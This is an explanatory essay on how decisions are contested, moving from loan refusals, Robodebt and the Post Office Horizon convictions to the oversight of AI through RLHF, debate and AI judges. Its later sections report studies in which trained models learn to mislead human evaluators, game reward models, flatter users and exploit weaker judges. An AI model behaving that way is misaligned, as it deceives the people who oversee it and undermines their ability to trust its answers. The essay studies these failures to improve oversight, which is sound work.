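Reversals can change behaviour even when they don't affect pay. Tennis officials' ratings left out Hawk-Eye results for the first couple of years, but their calls still changed. In Shavell's model, the penalty for a reversal could be a smaller pay rise, and a larger penalty leads to better decisions when appeals are unpredictable. If litigants are unequal, as in Hübert's analysis, a larger penalty could also make judges favour whoever can afford the better appeal. An institution could reduce that risk by basing pay on errors found in a random sample of decisions, because litigants' resources don't affect which cases are inspected. It would have to pay for the inspections and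 choose inspectors who recognise more than the most obvious errors.

Whether reviewers should explain their reversals depends partly on how good the reviewers are. Suppose the right award is $60,000 in half of a judge's cases and $140,000 in the other half, but neither she nor the litigants can predict which amount the appeals court will choose. In Shavell's model, the threat of appeal then moves her awards towards the average, $100,000, in every case. If the appeals court explained what distinguished the two kinds of case, she could get both right.

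Suppose instead that $100,000 is always the right award, and the appeals court errs by $40,000 in one direction or the other. A judge who can't predict the court's errors will aim for the average of its awards, $100,000, and be right. If the court's published reasons let her predict its errors, the threat of reversal would push her to make the same ones.

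## Contesting decisions made by machines

Judges and umpires sometimes decide differently after a reversal, but a computer program that refuses loans keeps applying the same rule until someone changes the program. One mistake in the rule can therefore harm thousands of people. How much harm it does depends largely on whether those people can show that a decision was wrong, and whether anyone corrects the rule when one of them succeeds.

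### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a £10,000 loan. The bank's program estimates that she has a 74% chance of repaying it, and the bank lends only to applicants above 80%. Its records show that she earns £2,500 a month and pays £1,125 of that, or 45%, towards existing debts.

The bank could explain the refusal by telling her that her debts are too high for her income. It could also tell her that the program would approve her if her debt payments were below 40% of her income. She could then pay off enough debt to cut her payments by a little over £125 a month, and apply again. Researchers call this recourse, meaning a way to get a better decision next time.

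Now suppose the £1,125 includes £200 a month for a car loan that she finished repaying last year. Her debt payments are really 37% of her income, so the program would have approved her if the bank's records had been right. Contestation would mean proving that the records are wrong. If she followed the recourse advice instead, she would be paying off other debts to make up for the bank's mistake.

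Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the applicant assumes. An applicant who wants recourse accepts that the decision was correct and asks what to change about herself, while one who contests it thinks it was incorrect and looks for evidence to overturn it. Huang and Grote add that recourse usually suits both the applicant and the bank, which gains a better borrower, but a bank may prefer that nobody discovers its mistakes.

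A refusal can be wrong in more than one sense. Let p(x) be the true chance that someone with characteristics x repays, and τ the bank's threshold. Given her true characteristics, the bank should approve her if

p(x) > τ

but it actually approves her if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is what the bank has on file and p̂ is the program's estimate. The refusal can be wrong because the file is wrong, because the estimate is wrong, or both. In a stronger sense, it is wrong if she would in fact have repaid. Even a perfect program makes many errors of that kind. Out of 100 applicants who each have a 74% chance of repaying, the bank refuses about 74 who would have repaid, and nobody can tell in advance which ones they are.

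### What an explanation can prove

The advice about the 40% limit is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. Here it happens to expose the error, because she can work out that her debt payments are already below 40%. But the program might also have approved her if she had spent two more years in her job. If the bank told her only that, she would learn nothing about the car loan. Huang and Grote point out that a bank would find such errors more reliably by asking applicants to check their records.

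They think counterfactual explanations are more useful for showing discrimination. If the program refused a woman but would have approved the same application from a man, she has a complaint even if its estimate of her chance of repaying is accurate. However, the bank has little reason to volunteer that it would have approved a man, and testing one characteristic at a time may miss discrimination. A program might refuse a black woman, and still refuse her if she were white or if she were a man, but approve a white man with the same finances. With n yes-or-no characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

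Freiesleben and colleagues examine challenges to a decision's accuracy and find that common explanation methods prove less than people hope. One of them, LIME, estimates how small changes to each piece of data would affect the program's output. Suppose it shows that the program puts the woman's chance of repaying at 74% for £10,000 and 76% for £12,000, so asking for more money would have helped her. If a larger loan is never easier to repay, at least one of those estimates is wrong. But the error may be only in the £12,000 estimate. If the true figures are 74% and 70%, the bank was right to refuse her.

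Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods. If an explanation conflicts with sound common sense, the program errs somewhere near the applicant's case, but nearly every program errs somewhere. Such a conflict may be enough to meet a low standard for starting a review, but it does not justify reversing the decision.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a bank to change its decision by its own standards.

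Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. The woman would need to prove that she has repaid the car loan and show that the program approves her with the corrected data. To do that, she needs to see her data and run the program on the corrected version. The bank could reply that the program might be wrong about her corrected data, but that would cast doubt on the program it uses for everyone else.

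A loan applicant might have evidence that the program never considers, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A student accused of cheating by detection software might have early drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues show that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of errors if the decision-maker makes the best possible use of all of it. A bank can only approximate the best possible use, because it has no statistics on applicants with contracts like this one and applicants will send only the evidence that helps them, so somebody has to judge how much weight to give the contract.

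The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good programs, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers with which training starts. Suppose the bank trains 100 versions that are equally accurate overall, and 60 would refuse the woman while 40 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 versions are wrong about her. In general,

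P(a randomly chosen version is wrong about her) ≥ the smaller of the two shares

Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a reason to overturn the decision, which seems too strong. The 40% is a minimum error rate for picking a version at random, and the bank has already picked one that refuses her. If refusing her is correct, all 60 versions that refuse her are right. The split shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason to review her case. Even agreement among all 100 versions would be weak evidence that the decision was right, because they learned from the same data and could share its errors.

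### Five ways a challenge can fail

Good evidence against an automated decision does not help a person who has nowhere to present it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge to such a decision can fail. The table applies them to the loan.

| Failure | What happens to the refused borrower | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank gives no reason | A duty to explain |
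| Explanation without evidence | She hears that her debts are too high but cannot check the figures | Access to her data and a way to test the program |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that she repaid the car loan, but nobody will hear her complaint | A right to appeal |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer rejects her appeal, and no rule states what she had to prove | Published criteria |
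| Standards without remedies | The bank admits its mistake but leaves the car loan on her record | A duty to correct it |

Stewart argues that laws and researchers have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four. To address explanation without evidence, he proposes letting people run up to 50 altered versions of their own application through the program. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60, but scores 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. She could then appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. A dishonest employer might make the program behave better during these tests than on real applications, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart therefore also wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

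He supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 out of 109, and people without any won 1 out of 11. Among those with access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference, and they won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none.

Stewart accepts that these figures do not show that access causes people to win, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. His coding weakens the comparison further. He classified every case himself, and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. His tables also give different counts of people without access who lost (10 and 12). And he counts the plaintiffs in *Force v. Facebook* as having had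 full access and lost because US law protects platforms from liability, although the court dismissed the case before they could demand the company's internal documents.

### What the law grants

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate such a decision, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The article does not specify what a person must prove to succeed.

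Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a human really makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, by holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the automated system had used her data, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can also be read as giving people a right to test the program, but neither ruling established that right.

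The EU's AI Act classes most systems for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a human can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance on them and override them. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the part such a system played in a decision, even if a human made the final choice, but it does not add a right to contest the decision.

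Neither article is much help to a refused borrower in December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses and reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86 by name, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. Article 86 therefore appears to be in force. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. Even after that, the Act will generally exempt a high-risk system already in use until its design changes significantly,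 though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate serious decisions more freely, but tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement", so having an employee merely click "approve" should not exempt a decision.

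These rights to contest cover a decision about one person. If the woman wins because the program misreads every repaid car loan, her win does not by itself help other applicants with such loans.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. If someone could not explain a mismatch between those records and the income they had reported, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

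Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100, the scheme would conclude that the government had overpaid him by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights:

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

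He reported his income correctly and owes nothing. To prove it, he might have to find payslips that were several years old.

In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside several of these debts because an average could not show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. Other members made similar rulings. The government cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. It did not appeal against Carney's rulings. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. Decisions at Carney's level usually remained private, so people with identical debts had little chance of learning that someone had already won.

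The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In 2021, a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

The tribunal had found the error, but correcting individual cases did not reliably lead to correcting the rule. Making every ruling by a single tribunal member binding would be risky, because the member might be wrong. It would be safer to require an agency that keeps losing on the same ground either to appeal to a court whose answer binds everyone or to stop using the method. Publishing the rulings would also help. The Robodebt royal commission recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that raised important legal or policy questions.

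### The Post Office cases

In 1999, the UK Post Office began using an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

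The defendants had courts, lawyers, rules of evidence and a right of appeal. But the main evidence that money was missing often came from Horizon, which the defendants said was wrong. English criminal courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence that could have rebutted this presumption, such as Fujitsu's records of known faults. The Post Office also told many sub-postmasters who reported problems that nobody else was having them.

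It may seem reasonable to trust a system that works for nearly every branch. But the courts saw only branches where it had shown a shortfall. Let t be the share of branches with a shortfall caused by theft, and e the share with a false shortfall caused by the software. If there are no other causes,

P(theft | shortfall) = t/(t + e)

As an illustration, suppose that out of 10,000 branches, ten have thefts and another ten have false shortfalls. Horizon would be correct for 99.9% of branches, but half of the sub-postmasters with shortfalls would be innocent. A second court looking at the same printouts would probably repeat the first court's mistake.

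The position changed when 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office together. Their experts were able to study Fujitsu's fault records, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

In Robodebt, the tribunal could compare the government's figure with payslips. The courts in the Post Office cases had more authority than the tribunal, but for years they lacked evidence independent of the machine. A borrower whom a bank has refused can contest the decision more easily if the company that made her an earlier car loan can confirm that she repaid it, because its records do not depend on the bank's.

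### Do human reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

The rights to human intervention assume that a person can recognise when the machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that called for human oversight with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected. They followed bad advice, and when they overrode the program they often made the result worse.

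Recent experiments mostly support his doubts. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from the AI model GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

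The doctors given ordinary advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial was small, and doctors with a real patient could order another test. But these doctors knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore its advice.

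Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on hiring and lending, with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Some participants received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. This may be partly because a person who reads one application at a time cannot easily tell that the system treats women worse on average.

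Evidence from a real court is more encouraging. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail. The judge saw a program's recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, but following the program every time would generally have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. This last finding is less certain, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

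The judge probably did better than the doctors because the judge disagreed with the program quite often and could draw on information the program did not use. Reviewers who see only the program's data and its answer are less likely to notice a mistake.

### Why keep a human reviewer?

Most of these experiments tested whether people find errors without help. In a contested case, the person affected can point to the error, which makes the reviewer's job easier. When people choose which decisions to appeal, a larger share of those the reviewer sees is also likely to be wrong, as with the court that decided 1,000 disputes. A reviewer who adds errors when monitoring a program may therefore correct many when hearing appeals.

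A human can also consider evidence that the program can't take as input, such as the woman's new job contract. An AI system might learn to read such contracts, so this argument may weaken with time.

Other arguments, including one about dignity, do not depend on accuracy. A person who loses her home or income because of a decision may reasonably want to put her case to someone who can understand what it means to her and who has to answer her. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a related argument, based on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily if they have had a say, if the process seems neutral and respectful, and if they understand the reasons. He concludes that even a system that performs well needs a credible way to have its decisions reconsidered, with an impartial reviewer and a remedy.

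Acceptance can be dangerous if the reviewer rarely finds mistakes. A friendly hearing might persuade the woman to stop complaining while the car loan stays on her record. Green likewise thinks oversight policies can make a faulty program look safe enough to use. Abiri also worries about empty ceremony, and wants reviews to be able to correct both outcomes and rules.

The reviewer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a bank gives an employee 200 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She cannot call the company that made the car loan, but her name is on the decision, and the bank can blame her for any mistake.

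Green would require an agency to show that its form of human oversight works before relying on it. A bank could test its reviewer by mixing refusals it knows are wrong into her ordinary cases and counting how many she reverses. If she misses most of them, the bank should not be able to defend the next wrong refusal by saying that a human checked it.

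## When the reviewer knows less than the system under review

An employee who checks a refused loan can understand the mistake once someone points it out, since it may only be that the lender counted a debt the applicant had already repaid. But a person checking a long program written by an AI system may read the faulty code and not recognise the error.

Reviewers who reduce errors usually have more time or better evidence than the first judge, or at least make different mistakes. Someone grading an advanced AI system may have none of these advantages. The system may know more about the subject than she does, she may have only a few minutes, and a convincing wrong answer can lead her to make the same mistake as the system.

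Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. So a reviewer can learn something useful from a system she doesn't fully trust.

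### Ratings as a training signal

Developers use people's ratings to train AI systems as well as to measure them. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People rate the system's answers, or say which of two answers is better.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the system so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

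The truth affects this process only as far as the raters can recognise it. If c is the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers they approve, then

approval rate = ca + (1 − c)f

Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If the system improves until 75% of its answers are correct, approval rises to 70%. Approval rises by the same amount, and training rewards the system equally, if half its answers are still wrong but the wrong ones become convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them.

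A litigant who learns that a judge likes confident witnesses might use this once or twice. But a system in training is rated many thousands of times, so any consistent weakness in the raters can shape its behaviour, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

When reviewers know less than the system they are judging, one result is flattery. Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings used in training and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

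Flattery also makes asking the system whether it is sure an unreliable way to check an answer. A system that has learned to please may withdraw a correct answer as readily as a wrong one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving in looks the same from the outside as correcting a real error. So a reviewer who gets the system to change its answer can't count that as evidence that she was right.

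### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

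The researchers compared each model before and after training. For the questions, they tried two reward models: a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and a specific one based on judgements of similar arguments. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases.

| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
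|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence and at keeping a wrong argument consistent. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

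Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more correct and misled people far less. The fault therefore seems to lie in rewarding approval rather than in training itself.

The experiment used small models, which are now old, and evaluators with strict time limits. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, not on a human rating. The researchers chose those tests to imitate the simple ones people wrote.

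*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern with a newer model and an AI judge in place of the human raters. The model was trained on mathematics problems and rewarded for solutions that a weaker model, the judge, approved. As training went on, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

People also can't count on false claims sounding false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure, AI models were about as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. The models had less success with a falsehood when the listener was already confident of the truth, but a reviewer who knows less than the system will often be unsure.

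### Two systems before one judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. As in Shavell's account of appeals, the judge relies on someone who may know where the mistake is and has a reason to point it out. The proposal assumes that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a large software change. One system writes the change, and a second claims that one of the functions gives the wrong result for a specific input. The first traces the calculation step by step. The second picks out one step and says a library (a collection of ready-made code) does not behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the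 documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version number in a moment, without understanding the rest of the program.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. In most experiments, though, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so it is a worse adviser than a typical AI system and an easy baseline for debate to beat.

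*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging early results. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, and they argued over two answers to a question about it. They had three rounds of up to 150 words each, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with no help. The figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

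The researchers also selected more persuasive arguments to roughly imitate training. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. This matters more than the average scores because training for approval will make systems more persuasive.

The design favoured debate in some ways. The judges lacked only information, and the marked quotations let them trust part of what they read. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without that check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

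*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer unaided.

In experiments where the system chose its own side, it chose the right answer for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task, but judges found a lone consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

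### What later debates found

Two later experiments with human judges measured what people believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 participants across all their experiments. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after. (For the first row, "before" means the accuracy of judges who saw only the question.)

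| Experiment | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

Just over half of the 16-point gain in the last row could have come from guessing. There were two possible answers, so if the debates had only made judges abandon their opinions and guess, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. Combining several judges' answers after the debate, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65%.

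Debate sometimes made AI judges less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Part of the difference may depend on whether the critic knows anything the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of merely summarising them. In those pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but one would expect the critic's accuracy to matter, since a critic who can't spot errors can't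 help the judge find them.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. Argument may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In one set of comparisons in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did about 6% better when the two systems worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did about 3% better with a debate.

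These experiments used debate to judge answers, but its original purpose was to train systems. A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues used it for training. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, decided who had won. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

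With no critic, the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and training without a critic. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

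But in early trials, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly.

### Arguments too tangled to check

The software example went well because the second system could find the exact step that was wrong. A dishonest system can make this very hard by breaking an easy question into many difficult claims. Its opponent may know the conclusion is false, and so at least one of the claims must be, without being able to work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

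They propose changing what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate, the two systems have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

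The estimator no longer has to find the false claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither system can locate it, the estimator can give many claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable, so the estimator wins. For a large program, this means the author has to supply enough tests to make it likely that the program works, instead of challenging the reviewer to find the bug.

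Some correct arguments also lose under these rules. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims all to be true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰), but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Hardly anyone could judge single claims precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their claims change slightly. An argument that needed only 60 of the 100 claims to be true would be much more stable.

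When the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. The method therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. These results are mathematical proofs about idealised players, and they assume that people judge the small claims correctly. The July 2026 version of the paper explains that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of its definition of stability, and that three researchers now listed as authors had found and fixed the error.

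### AI systems that check AI systems

Developers increasingly have AI systems check other AI systems because human review is slow and expensive. As with any second opinion, this helps more when the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap, using a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. It is zero if two models' mistakes overlap only as much as expected from their accuracy, and higher if they overlap more. Mistakes overlapped more among more capable models.

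Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 90% of the first's mistakes. With a score of 0.5 on a simpler version of the statistic, it would catch only 45%. It would confirm the other 55%, and someone who saw the two models agree would become more confident in a wrong answer.

The researchers also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A company therefore can't avoid favouritism just by stopping models from marking their own work.

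These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may differ in how much their errors overlap. Having different reviewers also helped in newer work. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate they had read. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed several models with different assigned personas. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% after discussion, though that drop could be due to chance.

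In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% and 8.6%). In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often (27.8%, against 11.1% for correct ones). Discussion among copies is therefore a poor substitute for a reviewer with different blind spots. For the same reason, a less capable reviewer can be worth having. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more from weak models that differed more from them.

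### Approval before an action

So far we have discussed answers, which someone can correct later. AI systems that act for people can also delete files, send money or email customers. If nobody can undo the action, an appeal may bring compensation or prevent a repeat, but it can't restore what was lost. The alternative is to require approval before the system acts.

Approval is worth requiring if

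psH > (1 − p)jB + c

where p is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, H is the harm it would do, s is the share of wrong actions the reviewer stops, j is the share of right actions she stops by mistake, B is the cost of stopping one of those, and c is the cost of a review.

Suppose one deletion in a thousand is wrong and would do $50,000 of harm. If the reviewer stops 60% of the wrong deletions, she saves $30 per request on average. If she also stops 5% of the correct ones, each at a loss of $200, and a review costs $5, then reviewing costs about $15 per request. The review is worth having, but it would only break even if she stopped 30% of the wrong deletions.

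Now suppose the company keeps deleted files for a month and can restore them for $1,000. If someone notices the mistake in time, the harm falls from $50,000 to $1,000, and approval would save only 60 cents per request. It is then better to let the system act and correct its mistakes afterwards. Keeping the files also saves an average of $49 per deletion, more than the reviewer did. So before hiring a reviewer, it makes sense to ask whether the action could be made reversible.

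Approval in advance has several weaknesses that an appeal does not. The reviewer must decide before anyone has seen the consequences. Nearly all the requests she sees are fine, because no injured person has picked out the doubtful ones, so she may get into the habit of approving them. She may also hear arguments only from the system that wants permission. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, student programmers spent about nine minutes on each program and approved 48% of the trained model's wrong ones. A reviewer with the same error rate would stop only about half of the wrong actions.

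A reviewer who knows less than the system can at least recover from a wrong refusal, because the system can submit the request again with better evidence. A wrong approval is permanent, so she should refuse when in doubt, although a system that needs permission for every step would be of little use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method, with statistical guarantees, for supervising AI systems through multi-step tasks.

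She could also ask a second system, preferably from a different developer, to argue against the request. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, but the judges also rejected some right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile when a wrongful refusal costs $200 and a wrongful approval costs $50,000.
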